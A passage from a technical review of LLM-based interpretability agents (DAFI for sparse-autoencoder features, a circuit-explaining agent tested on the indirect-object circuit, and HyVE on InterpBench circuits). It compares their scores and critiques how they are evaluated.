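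Suppose the feature raises "cute" by 4, "lovely" by 3, "adorable" by 2 and "Tuesday" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 2. The hypothesis "affectionate words" fits the first three, so it scores (4 + 3 + 2)/10 = 0.9. The hypothesis "adjectives" fits those three and also "fierce", so it scores (9 − 2)/10 = 0.7.

The subtraction corrects a fault in an early version, which counted only promoted tokens and so rewarded vague descriptions. The correction is mild, because the description "adjectives" would still comfortably pass DAFI's threshold of 0.5. If the suppressed tokens had all been nouns, the subtraction would not have lowered its score at all.

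The functional score is a judge's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the evidence supports the proposed relation. A score of 1 means the evidence supports no relation, and a pass requires at least 4.

### From a failed test to the next one

With three scores, DAFI can usually tell which hypothesis needs work. Its repair rules match each kind of failure with a next step:

| What failed | DAFI's diagnosis | Next step |
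|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The positive prompts miss the real trigger | Narrow the hypothesis to the observed tokens and write new positive prompts |
| Boundary rejection | The hypothesis covers nearby texts that it should exclude | Add exclusions and write harder boundary prompts |
| Output score | The hypothesis misses promoted tokens or fits suppressed ones | Look at more tokens, change the steering prompts or revise the hypothesis |
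| Functional score | The relation is wrong or lacks evidence | Revise it, or steer in another context, position or strength |
| One score rose but another fell | The repair had a side effect | Go back to the best earlier version, then try another kind of repair or stop |

One feature in layer 18 failed every test at first because its input hypothesis mixed "added" with words about supplements. After five rounds, the hypothesis covered words for adding in several languages and excluded "extra" and "supplementary". The feature then had an input score of 1.0, an output score of 0.93 and a functional score of 5.

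The rule for boundary rejection looks risky, though. If "Persian cats" becomes "Persian cats, but not dogs or lions", the LLM will probably write boundary prompts about dogs and lions. The feature will stay inactive on these, so the score will rise even though the label is still too narrow and should be widened to "cats". Asking for harder boundary prompts may prevent this false improvement, but prompts from an LLM that has not seen the label would be a better check.

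DAFI reruns only the steps that a repair affects, for up to ten rounds, and then returns the three hypotheses from the best round. A round that passes all three tests ranks above one that does not, and rounds are otherwise ranked by score. Because all three hypotheses come from the same round, DAFI can't combine the best input hypothesis from one round with the best output hypothesis from another.

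### Results against SAGE and Token Change

Liu and colleagues used 100 features of Gemma-2-2B to compare DAFI with SAGE, which tests several explanations in parallel. DAFI's first-round scores show how much of the difference came from refinement.

| | SAGE | DAFI, first round | DAFI, best round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation coverage | 84.6% | 83.8% | 91.6% |
| Boundary rejection | 72.8% | 80.4% | 91.2% |
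| **Input score** | **78.3%** | **82.1%** | **91.4%** |

DAFI was ahead of SAGE even before it refined its hypotheses. An LLM writes the first hypotheses after reading Neuronpedia's activating texts, much as it would write a single-pass label. Their whole lead came from boundary rejection, a test that SAGE was not built for and that has no counterpart in the two scores Han and colleagues used. Coverage is closer to SAGE's own goal, and the final gap on coverage is 7 points instead of 13.

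DAFI's output score was 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for Token Change. Token Change makes one attempt and used about 4,800 tokens per feature, while DAFI used 758,000 for all three hypotheses and SAGE used 796,000. The original Token Change method also amplifies features in random text. DAFI's output score uses text that activates the feature, where amplification may have a different effect.

Results by layer are available for a pool of 250 features that includes these 100. Each cell shows the results from the first round and the best round, in that order.

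| Layer | Input score | Output score | Passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.8% → 96.0% | 23.0% → 68.2% | 10% → 84% |
| 6 | 81.5% → 93.6% | 31.3% → 71.4% | 6% → 74% |
| 12 | 82.2% → 92.3% | 27.6% → 66.4% | 6% → 74% |
| 18 | 80.2% → 90.6% | 33.8% → 71.9% | 4% → 78% |
| 24 | 79.5% → 94.0% | 46.8% → 69.7% | 14% → 90% |
| **All** | **83.3% → 93.3%** | **32.5% → 69.5%** | **8% → 80%** |

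Refinement improved the output hypotheses most. In the first round, they scored only slightly better than Token Change on the 100 features, so most of DAFI's lead on output came from refinement. Input hypotheses in layer 0 had little room to improve, perhaps because many features there respond to simple patterns such as word fragments and capital letters.

DAFI's loop averaged 2.9 rounds per feature. It took no more than two rounds for 145 of the 250 features and reached the limit of ten for eight. The weaker of coverage and rejection improved for 35% of features and fell for only one feature. Declines would be rare in any case, because DAFI keeps the best round.

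### How much of the gain is selection?

DAFI reports the winning round's scores, which biases them upward because it uses the same measures to guide revisions and choose the winner. Fresh test prompts would remove this bias, which matters in practice because there are so few prompts. The published averages are consistent with five positive and five boundary prompts per feature, which would make four out of five a pass. A hypothesis whose positive prompts activate the feature only 60% of the time has a 34% chance of getting at least four out of five in one attempt, and a 71% chance of doing so at least once in three independent attempts.

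When Liu and colleagues raised that cut-off from 0.8 to 0.9, which would require five out of five, the share of features that passed all three tests fell from 80% to 50%.

Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The average output score more than doubled in about three rounds, and it rose more in the weakest layers, as one would expect from real repairs. But the size of the true improvement is unknown, and there was no control run that generated as many new hypotheses without feedback.

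One result comes from a benchmark outside the loop, AxBench, which tests whether steering a feature adds a chosen concept to the output while the text stays fluent and follows instructions. An LLM read DAFI's hypotheses and scores for 500 concept-feature pairs and predicted which features would steer well. Averaged across stricter and looser selections, the benefit was 23% higher than with no selection and 31% higher than with a filter from Arad and colleagues, which keeps features that strongly promote their own top tokens.

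That filter therefore did slightly worse here than no filter. In its original test, on the larger Gemma-2-9B, it had raised steering scores in one layer from 0.29 to 0.55. The two tests used different models, judges and steering strengths, so the difference is weak evidence about which filter is better in general. The AxBench result is good evidence that DAFI's descriptions contain useful information about steering, but there was no run with first-round hypotheses to test whether refinement added any of it.

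### A general coding agent

Liu and colleagues used Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, to test whether DAFI's special repair rules are necessary. They gave it the same basic pipeline, scorer and ten-round limit as DAFI, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the underlying model, and let it decide what to change. They ran it on 25 features, once with a token budget and once without.

| | Claude Code, limited | Claude Code, unlimited | DAFI |
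|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Input score | 84.0% | 94.0% | 91.4% |
| Output score | 35.0% | 54.8% | 66.7% |
| Functional score | 2.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Tokens per feature | 3.1 million | 13.3 million | 0.76 million |

Without a limit, Claude Code did slightly better than DAFI on input and worse on output, and it used more than 17 times as many tokens. It passed all three tests for 19 of the 25 features. So a general agent can find good input hypotheses without DAFI's repair rules.

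The limited run is a weak comparison. Claude Code could always finish its first round, which used four times DAFI's average. Most of its runs probably ended after that round, which would explain why its scores resemble DAFI's before refinement.

### Stored skills

DAFI saves successful repairs as "case skills" and turns recurring patterns into general skills, which guide its work on later features. Liu and colleagues tested DAFI on 50 held-out features before it had any skills and again after every 20 features it interpreted. After 120 features, the share that passed all three tests had risen from 58% to 92%, and the average number of rounds had fallen from 4.0 to 2.4. Most of the gain in passes came from the first 20 features.

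The skills also helped with a different model and SAE. On 100 features of Qwen3-1.7B, they raised the input score from 75.3% to 80.5% and the output score from 41.7% to 49.0%, and reduced token use by 14.5%.

A rise from 29 to 46 passes on the same 50 features is too large to dismiss as noise, but it is less clear what DAFI learned. It counts a repair as successful when the scores improve, so its skills could include better ways to investigate features and better ways to word hypotheses for the scorer. Testing the held-out hypotheses on a measure that never guided a repair would help separate the two.

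In the main results, the rise from 8% to 80% measures the combined effect of the loop and the skills. DAFI interpreted 200 of the 250 features in the pool while it was collecting skills. The other 50 are the held-out features, and their scores come from after the 120th feature.

### Testing every token in the vocabulary

DAFI's short-context token probing puts each of Gemma-2's 255,994 ordinary tokens after a start-of-text marker and records which ones activate the feature, so DAFI doesn't need a large body of text to start. It can then try other templates, such as placing each token after a chosen word.

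One feature in layer 18 stayed inactive on every token in the first scan. When DAFI put "Despite" before each token, 39 tokens activated the feature, including "soundness", "flawless" and "reassurance". For another feature in that layer, Neuronpedia's 45 example texts mostly suggested that it responds to the English word "the". DAFI's probing found that it also responds to "inthe", the Italian "nel" and "nella", which mean "in the", and related forms in several other languages.

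Gur-Arieh and colleagues had earlier used a similar technique on "dead" features, which no text in Neuronpedia's sample had activated. They activated 62% of the dead features they tried in the residual stream and 9% of those they tried in MLP layers. In nearly three quarters of the successful cases, a start marker and a single token were enough.

Across the 100 features, hypotheses based on probing started with an input score of 72.7% and reached 88.5%, compared with 91.4% for those based on Neuronpedia's texts. Probing a single feature ran an average of 0.59 million tokens through the target model, while a scan like Neuronpedia's takes 4.7 million. But the same scan can be used for every feature, whereas extra probes are run for one feature at a time, and probing all 100 features took 8.8 million tokens. Probing is therefore best suited to a few features of special interest, as long as they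 don't depend on a long context.

### Do other judges agree?

GPT-5.6-Sol rescored the output and functional hypotheses for the 250 features without seeing the original scores. It agreed with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pass or fail decision on 87.1% of output scores and 80.4% of functional scores. The agreement on functional scores is only moderate, since two judges who each passed 80% of features at random would agree on 68% of them.

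Two of the paper's authors also rated 40 functional hypotheses without seeing DAFI's scores or each other's ratings. Their pass decisions matched DAFI's in 38 and 37 cases, and their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with its scores. This is good evidence that the functional score reflects what specialists find plausible. But a plausible account of how "cat" leads to "cute" can still be wrong, and neither check tested the hypotheses on new interventions.

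### How often the two ends differ

For 215 of the 250 features, both the input and the output hypothesis passed. An LLM, with some review by the authors, sorted these pairs into three groups:

| Relation | Share | Activates on | Promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent: the same concept | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
| Shift: different but connected concepts | 63.7% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
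| Break: no supported connection | 7.0% | "progress" | British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry" |

The last two groups make up 70.7% of these features, so for most of them, a label that correctly described the input would not have correctly described the output.

The exact percentage depends on what counts as "the same concept". One feature that activates on legal citations and promotes "Code", "enacted" and "statutes" is labeled a Shift, although its input and output seem about as closely related as construction materials and mortar. The two researchers chose the same relation for only 70% of their 40 features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a different method, sorting 100 features by hand, and found that descriptions based on the input and on the output were similar for 41%. Both studies therefore support the general finding that what activates a feature often differs from what it promotes,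 even if 70.7% is too precise.

The split between Shift and Break is more doubtful, because DAFI's procedure favors finding a connection. A feature cannot pass the functional test unless what activates it is connected to what it changes, however accurately DAFI describes both. Of the 215 features, 200 also passed this test and 15 failed, the same as the number of Breaks. For any other feature, DAFI could keep revising its hypotheses until the judge accepted a relation. A simple control would pair one feature's input hypothesis with another's output hypothesis. If the judge often found a convincing link between these random pairs, many of the Shift labels would be weak evidence of a real connection.

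A feature's output effect can also change from one text to the next. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many contexts and compared the changes in the model's token scores. Few features changed the scores in a consistent direction. Features for facts about cities had more orderly effects than features for tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. A copying feature might promote "enlarged" in one prompt and "apple" in the next. "Repeats an earlier word" would describe it well, but a list of the tokens it promoted in five prompts would look random.

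A single feature can also need different output descriptions at different steering strengths, and DAFI's score covers only the settings DAFI chose. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied features whose top texts contained an AI's disclaimers about itself. Steering them made Qwen3-1.7B write in a contemplative voice and Gemma-2-2B write as a collective "we".

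## An agent for circuit components compared with a single pass

Attention heads move information between tokens, so a list of the texts that activate one explains very little. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built an agent that explains the parts of a circuit and compared it with a single pass in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026). The two methods performed about equally, as they had in the SPAR study. But this single pass was a much stronger baseline than Delphi, because it received results from the same tools the agent used. The paper later appeared in the proceedings of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models.

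Both systems start with 20 prompts for a task and a circuit that other researchers have found to carry it out. They have to identify what each attention head or MLP layer contributes. An LLM then groups the components by shared role and describes each group, without running any more experiments.

### The Mary and John circuit

The best-known circuit of this kind completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small gets about 80% of these prompts right, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the ability to 26 attention heads in seven groups. Haklay and colleagues leave out the backup name movers and use the other 18 heads, in six groups.

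At each token, a head spreads its attention over that token and the earlier ones as weights that sum to 1, and it copies information mainly from the tokens with the highest weights. Researchers name a head by its layer and its number within the layer, so 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9. In a sentence where John appears first, the groups work like this:

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repeat |
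| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Use that copy as another signal that "John" is a repeat |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, steer the name movers away from both Johns |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and copy the name into the prediction |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend like the name movers, but lower the score of the name |

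### Three tools

The simplest tool returns a head's attention pattern, its list of weights at a chosen token. At the final "to" in the Mary and John sentence, a name mover should put most of its weight on "Mary".

The logit lens shows which next tokens a component's output favors. It makes the same calculation as VocabProj, but with h, the component's output on one particular prompt, in place of a feature's fixed direction. A softmax then turns the token scores into probabilities:

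p = softmax(W_U · LayerNorm(h))

The top token for head 9.9 should therefore be "Mary" here and another name in the next sentence.

Neither tool shows whether the model uses the head's output. For that, the agent needs activation patching, which replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on another and measures how the prediction changes. The choice of second prompt determines what the test can reveal. Suppose the first prompt is the Mary and John sentence and the agent patches one head at the final "to":

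| Change in the second prompt | If the head carries the answer's name | If the head carries the position of the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| "Alice" replaces "Mary" | "Mary" becomes less likely and "Alice" more likely | No change |
| The first two names trade places | No change | "Mary" becomes less likely |

The first result would suggest that the head is a name mover, and the second that it is an S-inhibition head, although S-inhibition heads also carry some information about the name itself. If neither change has any effect, the head may be irrelevant, or it may have received the same information from both prompts.

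### One round on head 9.9

The agent begins with attention patterns and logit-lens results for ten of the prompts. In each round it analyzes the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses and requests new experiments, stating the purpose of each. Its instructions require patching.

In the first results for head 9.9, the head attended from the final "to" mainly to the name that wasn't the giver's. It gave "Joseph" a weight of 0.81 when Gregory was the giver, and "Ryan" a weight of 0.87 when Kenneth was. The logit lens often gave the attended name a probability above 0.9.

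The agent proposed five explanations. The head might find the recipient of a gift, or whichever person is not acting, whatever the verb. It might track the first name in an "X and Y" phrase, attend to fixed positions early in the sentence, or combine the idea of giving with the word "to". All five fit the results so far. These are some of the prompts the agent wrote for the indirect-object task:

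| What the agent wanted to test | Its prompt |
|---|---|
| Whether the verb has to be about giving | "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to" |
| Whether the order of the names matters | "Jennifer and Stephen went to the station. Stephen gave a necklace to" |
| What happens if both people act | "Mark wrote and James read the letter, Mark then handed it to" |
| Whether the names have to be human | "The company and the client discussed terms. The company sent a proposal to" |

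The Sarah prompt is the most useful because it tests both the gift hypothesis and the first-name hypothesis. It describes talking rather than giving, and Michael is the second name, so strong attention to Michael would count against both.

The test of name order was weaker. The agent paired the Jennifer prompt with one in which Ryan gives Kenneth a ring, and both prompts put the giver second. A head that always attended to the first name would pass both. The agent could learn about order only by comparing these prompts with ones that put the giver first.

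In its final explanation, the agent said that when the current token is "to" after a verb such as "give", "hand" or "send", head 9.9 finds the person who is not acting. Removing the head's contribution lowered the probability of the right name by 0.08 to 0.16. The agent also reported that the head did not respond this way to companies or celestial bodies, a restriction missing from the published description.

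The agent was probably wrong to conclude that the head carries structural information rather than the identity of a name. It reached this conclusion because patching did not transfer specific names, but its logit-lens results showed the head's output pointing almost entirely to one name. The other name movers may have kept writing the original name and hidden the transferred one.

### The same tools without the choice

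For the single pass, Haklay and colleagues ran all the tools in advance on ten of the 20 prompts. For patching, they drew a second set of ten prompts at random from the task's dataset. Claude Opus 4.1, which the agent also used, then read all the results at once and described the component.

The single pass therefore had causal evidence about each component, which Neuronpedia's and Delphi's labels lack. But it could not choose its next experiment based on the result of the last one. For example, it could not test what head 9.9 does when a prompt is about a company, because every prompt in the dataset is about people. A tie in this comparison means that choosing experiments one at a time added little to a sensible fixed set, not that experiments are useless.

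The comparison isolates this freedom fairly well, but the agent also collected more evidence and had several rounds to think about it. Both differences should have helped the agent, which makes the tie more surprising.

Opus 4.1 is a 2025 model, well behind current ones. A newer model might design better experiments, but it would also interpret a fixed set of results better.

### Six circuits and no clear winner

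The test covered six circuits with published explanations. The last column is the share of components in the largest published group.

| Task | Target model | Components | Groups | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 | 22% |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 | 29% |
| Greater-than (a war that began in 1732 must end later) | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 | 67% |
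| Acronyms ("O" after "CE" for Chief Executive Officer) | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 | 50% |
| Colored objects (the color of one item in a list) | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 | 41% |
| Entity tracking (which object is in a given box) | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 | 63% |

A judge model, GPT-5, matched each explanation to one of the published group descriptions for that circuit. The main score was the share of components that GPT-5 matched to the right group. A second score was the share of whole-group descriptions that it matched correctly, and a third compared the groupings directly, without a judge. The researchers analyzed every component three times and grouped each set of results five times.

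The agent made 6,382 tool calls, averaging 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds per component analysis. The agent and the single pass had similar scores, and both agreed with the published explanations often but not consistently. Haklay and colleagues plot the accuracies by task without listing the values.

A better investigation has limited room to raise these scores. A system that described every component in the entity-tracking circuit as a member of the largest group would get 63% of them right. In the greater-than circuit, the published groups are simply all the heads and all the MLP layers. Both systems have access to each component's type, so they could sort this circuit perfectly without running an experiment.

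Token positions also reveal some of the grouping. As in earlier work, the LLM groups components separately for each position at which they act. In the Mary and John circuit, the previous-token heads act at a different position from all the others, so they are separated from the rest regardless of the explanations. These shortcuts help both systems equally and bring their scores closer together.

### A label that fits 42% of the time

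A tie could also arise if the published answers were wrong, because a system would then lose points for a correct explanation. The clearest candidate for a wrong answer is head 2.6 in Pythia-160M. Earlier researchers had called it a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues then tested the head on 150 samples from the Pile, a large collection of text, and found that the previous token received the highest attention in only 42% of cases.

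That makes the label incomplete, but perhaps not wrong. The original researchers were explaining the head's role in the indirect-object task, where a head can behave more regularly than in ordinary text.

The entity-tracking circuit has a larger problem. A typical prompt lists several objects and their boxes, then ends with "Box F contains the". The published explanation assigns 40 heads to a group called value fetchers, which should attend to the correct object and copy it. When Haklay and colleagues ran 500 examples, only 12 of the 40 heads attended most strongly to the correct object more than half the time. Head 15.5 did so in 90% of cases and head 14.13 in 2%. For head 24.5, the logit lens ranked a wrong object from the prompt first in 66% of cases.

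Some of the other 28 heads may still help, since attending to the right object 40% of the time is useful when there are many tokens to choose from. But "value fetcher" overstates what the whole group does, and this group makes up most of the largest circuit in the test.

Errors like these make the scores less reliable, but they don't show that the agent was better than the single pass. In the entity-tracking circuit, both systems described heads in ways that differed from the published account. Showing that errors in the reference answers hid an advantage for the agent would require correcting those answers and scoring both systems again.

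### A circuit the model had already read about

The indirect-object circuit is the most replicated one in the field, according to *CircuitKIT* (2026), and Wang and colleagues described it years before Opus 4.1 existed. Haklay and colleagues asked Opus 4.1 what it knew about the circuit, without experiments or web access. In the answer they print, the model places 16 of the 18 heads in their published groups, adds a few that don't belong, and omits the two negative name movers.

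The judge, GPT-5, could also recall the circuit, though less accurately. It named both name movers in layer 9 but credited the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research. The agent's summary of head 9.9 begins with the head's layer and number, so unless the researchers removed such references, GPT-5 could have recognized the head without evaluating the explanation.

It was hard to tell from the output whether Opus 4.1 was relying on memory of the original paper. Its investigations contained no mention of recognizing the task, and most of its explanations used different terms from the paper's, though the single pass described head 9.9 as a "name mover". Neither system reproduced the circuit perfectly, even though the model could list most of it when asked.

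An LLM can also guess a component's role without remembering it. When asked about the entity-tracking circuit, Opus 4.1 replied that it had no confirmed information, but outlined a plausible mechanism in which early heads link objects to boxes and later heads find the requested box and copy its contents. This is broadly what the published study found. With only two to seven groups to choose from, a reasonable guess may be enough for the judge to find the right match.

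To see how much the systems relied on evidence, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results of every experiment on the GPT-2 version of the indirect-object task. They shuffled each set of results at random and mixed it with the original:

noisy result = (1 − α) × original + α × shuffled

The results are intact at α = 0 and entirely shuffled at α = 1. Both systems scored much worse once α exceeded 0.7, but their scores changed little below that. If the systems had only been recalling the circuit from memory, their scores should not have dropped even at α = 1.

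The stability at lower levels may arise because the pattern survives the shuffle, rather than from memory. Head 9.9, for example, gave "Joseph" a weight of 0.81. If the shuffle moves that weight to a random token, then at α = 0.6, ignoring the small weights elsewhere, "Joseph" keeps 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.32 and the random token gets 0.6 × 0.81 = 0.49. One such result would be misleading, but over ten prompts the random token would keep changing while the recipient kept about a third of the total weight, so the pattern would still be easy to find. At α = 0.9 the recipient keeps only 0.08, which is hard to distinguish from the other weights.

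The drop at high noise isn't conclusive either. The agent is instructed to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so a model that remembered the right answer might still report what the shuffled data showed. The test shows that evidence can override memory when the two conflict, but memory may still help the model interpret an ambiguous result in normal use, where they agree.

A further simple check would be to give the heads false numbers, so that the model could not recall "9.9" from memory. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses a more thorough solution: circuits built so that the answer is known but unpublished.

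Memorization could explain a tie between the agent and the single pass on the indirect-object task, because neither needs good experiments to produce an answer the model has memorized. This explanation is weaker for the other circuits, where Haklay and colleagues did not confirm that the model had memorized the components' published roles.

### Details that earned no credit

Haklay and colleagues regard the agent's ability to test and refine its ideas as a key advantage over the single pass, but they score both methods only by comparing the final explanations with the published ones. For example, the agent found that head 9.9 ignores companies through an experiment the single pass could not run. This finding did not raise the agent's score, because GPT-5 only had to decide which of six groups the head belonged to. For the same reason, the agent's apparent mistake about names may not have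 lowered its score.

*Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) describes an unfinished system, MechEvalAgent, that evaluates an agent's process by checking whether the agent followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same results when repeated, and whether its findings generalize.

But good procedure is worthwhile only if it leads to better explanations. If the agent has learned more about head 9.9, its explanation should predict the head's behavior on new sentences about companies, planets and people more accurately than the single pass's explanation. That test would use measurements from the target model instead of published answers. Haklay and colleagues did not run this test, so the agent's extra details might be discoveries or overgeneralizations from a few prompts.

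### Swapping heads to check the groups

Haklay and colleagues did propose one measure that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. Each head has a KQ part, which determines where it attends, and an OV part, which determines what it copies. The researchers swapped one part at a time between every pair of heads in a circuit, over 40 prompts, and defined the distance between heads h₁ and h₂ as

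dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the swap. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

They then used these distances to calculate a silhouette score for each grouping. A head's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the heads in its own group and b is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.3, the score is 0.33. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives the average over all heads.

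| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, mean | Single pass, mean | Agent, best | Single pass, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Colored objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
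| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

The measure covers only attention heads. The greater-than task is absent, presumably because all the heads in that circuit belong to one group.

Averaged over the five tasks, the agent scored −0.01 and the single pass −0.03, compared with 0.13 for the published groups and −0.24 for random ones. The agent scored higher on both indirect-object circuits and slightly lower on the other three tasks. Scores typically varied between runs by about 0.1 in either direction. The gap between the systems was larger than this variation only on entity tracking, where the single pass did better.

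This is evidence that the tie doesn't come only from faulty published answers or a lenient judge, since the swaps involve neither. It doesn't rule out memorization, because a model that had memorized the published groups would score well here too.

The measure also has weaknesses. On four of the five tasks, groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree more closely with the published ones (rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.74), but on the Pythia circuit the correlation was only 0.03. Two heads with different roles may also look alike if each has little effect, because swapping them leaves the predictions unchanged. The swaps test only which heads belong together, so a system could group the name movers perfectly and still describe them wrongly.

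## HyVE: explanations checked against circuits with known roles

Published circuits are a poor standard for checking explanations, because some of their labels are doubtful and an LLM may have memorized them. Khan and colleagues avoided both problems by using small transformers that other researchers had trained to carry out known programs. (FIND also had known answers, but for standalone functions rather than parts of a transformer.) Their agent, HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), explains a circuit one component at a time. They ran it with and without its experiments. The explanations were better with the experiments, but the improvement was clear for only two of the four models.

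### From a program to a transformer

One of the programs reads a list of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". It marks every "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0, then averages the marks up to the current position. In the trained transformer, the MLP in layer 0 does the marking and head 2 in layer 1 does the averaging.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
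|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | c | x | a |
| Mark (layer 0 MLP) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average so far (layer 1, head 2) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match those of a transformer, and a compiler called Tracr converts them into transformer weights. Most of these weights are zero, so the compiled models are quite unlike normal ones. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained new transformers to copy the compiled models' internal steps as well as their outputs.

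They paired each component of the compiled model with one in the new model and made the same swap in both. Suppose both models read "c, x, a", but the marking component's output comes from a run on "x, c, a". The marks are now 1, 0, 0, so the compiled model outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3, and training pushes the new model towards the same answer. Training also penalizes any change in the output when they swap components that have no role in the program. This stops the new model from doing part of the calculation in those components.

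Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until both kinds of swap gave the right result on every validation input. The known roles are not exact, however, because setting the outputs of unused components to zero, instead of swapping them, affected some answers.

Khan and colleagues used 84 of these models and left out two versions of the indirect-object circuit because an LLM might remember it. They traced 163 components back to steps in the programs, wrote a short description of each and gave it one of five tags. The dataset, *AgenticInterpBench*, is public.

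| Tag | What the component does | Type | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Transforms the value at each position | MLP | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more signals | MLP | 33 |
| Indicator | Detects a property of one token | MLP | 15 |
| Aggregator | Summarizes several positions, for example as a count | Head | 32 |
| Router | Copies content from one position to another | Head | 11 |

In the running-fraction circuit, the MLP is an indicator and the head is an aggregator. Most circuits are about this small, with an average of 1.9 components.

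### One hypothesis at a time

HyVE receives the list of components and a few examples of inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. It takes each component through five steps:

1. **Observe.** It writes and runs code that records activations or attention patterns, without changing anything in the model.
2. **Hypothesize.** It states one falsifiable claim about what the component computes, which positions it uses and what it contributes to later steps.
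3. **Plan a test.** It chooses an intervention, such as activation patching, and writes down the result it expects if the claim is right. An absent, contrary or ambiguous effect counts as a refutation.
4. **Run the test.** It writes Python code and has up to five attempts to get the code working.
5. **Decide.** It marks the claim as supported or refuted. If refuted, the claim goes into the prompt for the next hypothesis.

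HyVE can try up to three hypotheses per component, then keeps the last one as a tentative explanation. After it has finished every component, it sees the five tags for the first time, assigns them and describes the overall task.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, HyVE found that the layer 0 MLP's output for "x" differed from its outputs for other letters by about 2.65, while those other outputs differed from one another by at most 0.07. It proposed that the MLP detects "x". It then replaced the output for "x" with the output for "c", which produced 97% of the expected change in the answer. The reverse replacement produced 99%.

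That test alone doesn't rule out the main rival explanation, that the MLP passes on the identity of every letter, since swapping "x" for "c" would then have the same effect. The observation step had already made this unlikely, because the differences among the other letters were tiny.

### Sequential or parallel hypotheses

HyVE is never told to propose a rival explanation, so it may accept the first claim that passes a test even if a different claim would have passed too. Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, recommended instead that scientists list alternative hypotheses and then choose an experiment that will exclude at least one. He quoted the geologist T. C. Chamberlin, who warned that people with a single hypothesis grow attached to it and start to force the facts to fit it.

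LLMs have a similar weakness. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to find a hidden rule about three numbers. On each turn, the model stated its guess, proposed three new numbers and learned whether they fitted the rule. With step-by-step reasoning turned on, Qwen3-32B tried one set that contradicted its guess for every seven that agreed, and it found the rule in 41% of games. When prompted to make each new set the opposite of the last in some respect, it tried about one contradicting set for every two that agreed, and it found the rule in 61% of games.

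If the true rule is narrower than the agent's guess, a set that fits the guess can still fail, which shows that the guess is wrong. But an agent that tests only such sets will not discover that its guess is too narrow. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) also found that agents often committed early to their first hypothesis, and that they changed several variables at once, which made the results hard to interpret.

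Keeping rival explanations open can also cause problems, mostly for weaker models. A second prompt in the number game made the model state both the rule and its opposite on every turn. By my calculation from the published scores, this raised average success from 42% to 57% for the six models that reasoned step by step, but lowered it from 19% to 13% for the five that did not. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), agents kept records of many hypotheses at once. GPT-5.5 reached a verdict on all of them, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini left an average of 36% unresolved. Another danger, seen in SAGE, is that several overlapping hypotheses can all pass if no test separates them.

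HyVE's sequential design is easy to follow and ties every verdict to one experiment. Khan and colleagues did not try a version that keeps several hypotheses open, so we can't tell from their results which design explains circuits better. A small change would be to require each test plan to include one rival hypothesis and a result that the rival does not predict. This would give HyVE some of the benefit of the competing hypotheses that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando use, without a long list to manage.

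### Results for four models

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag accuracy | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Description quality | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Task accuracy | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code success | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
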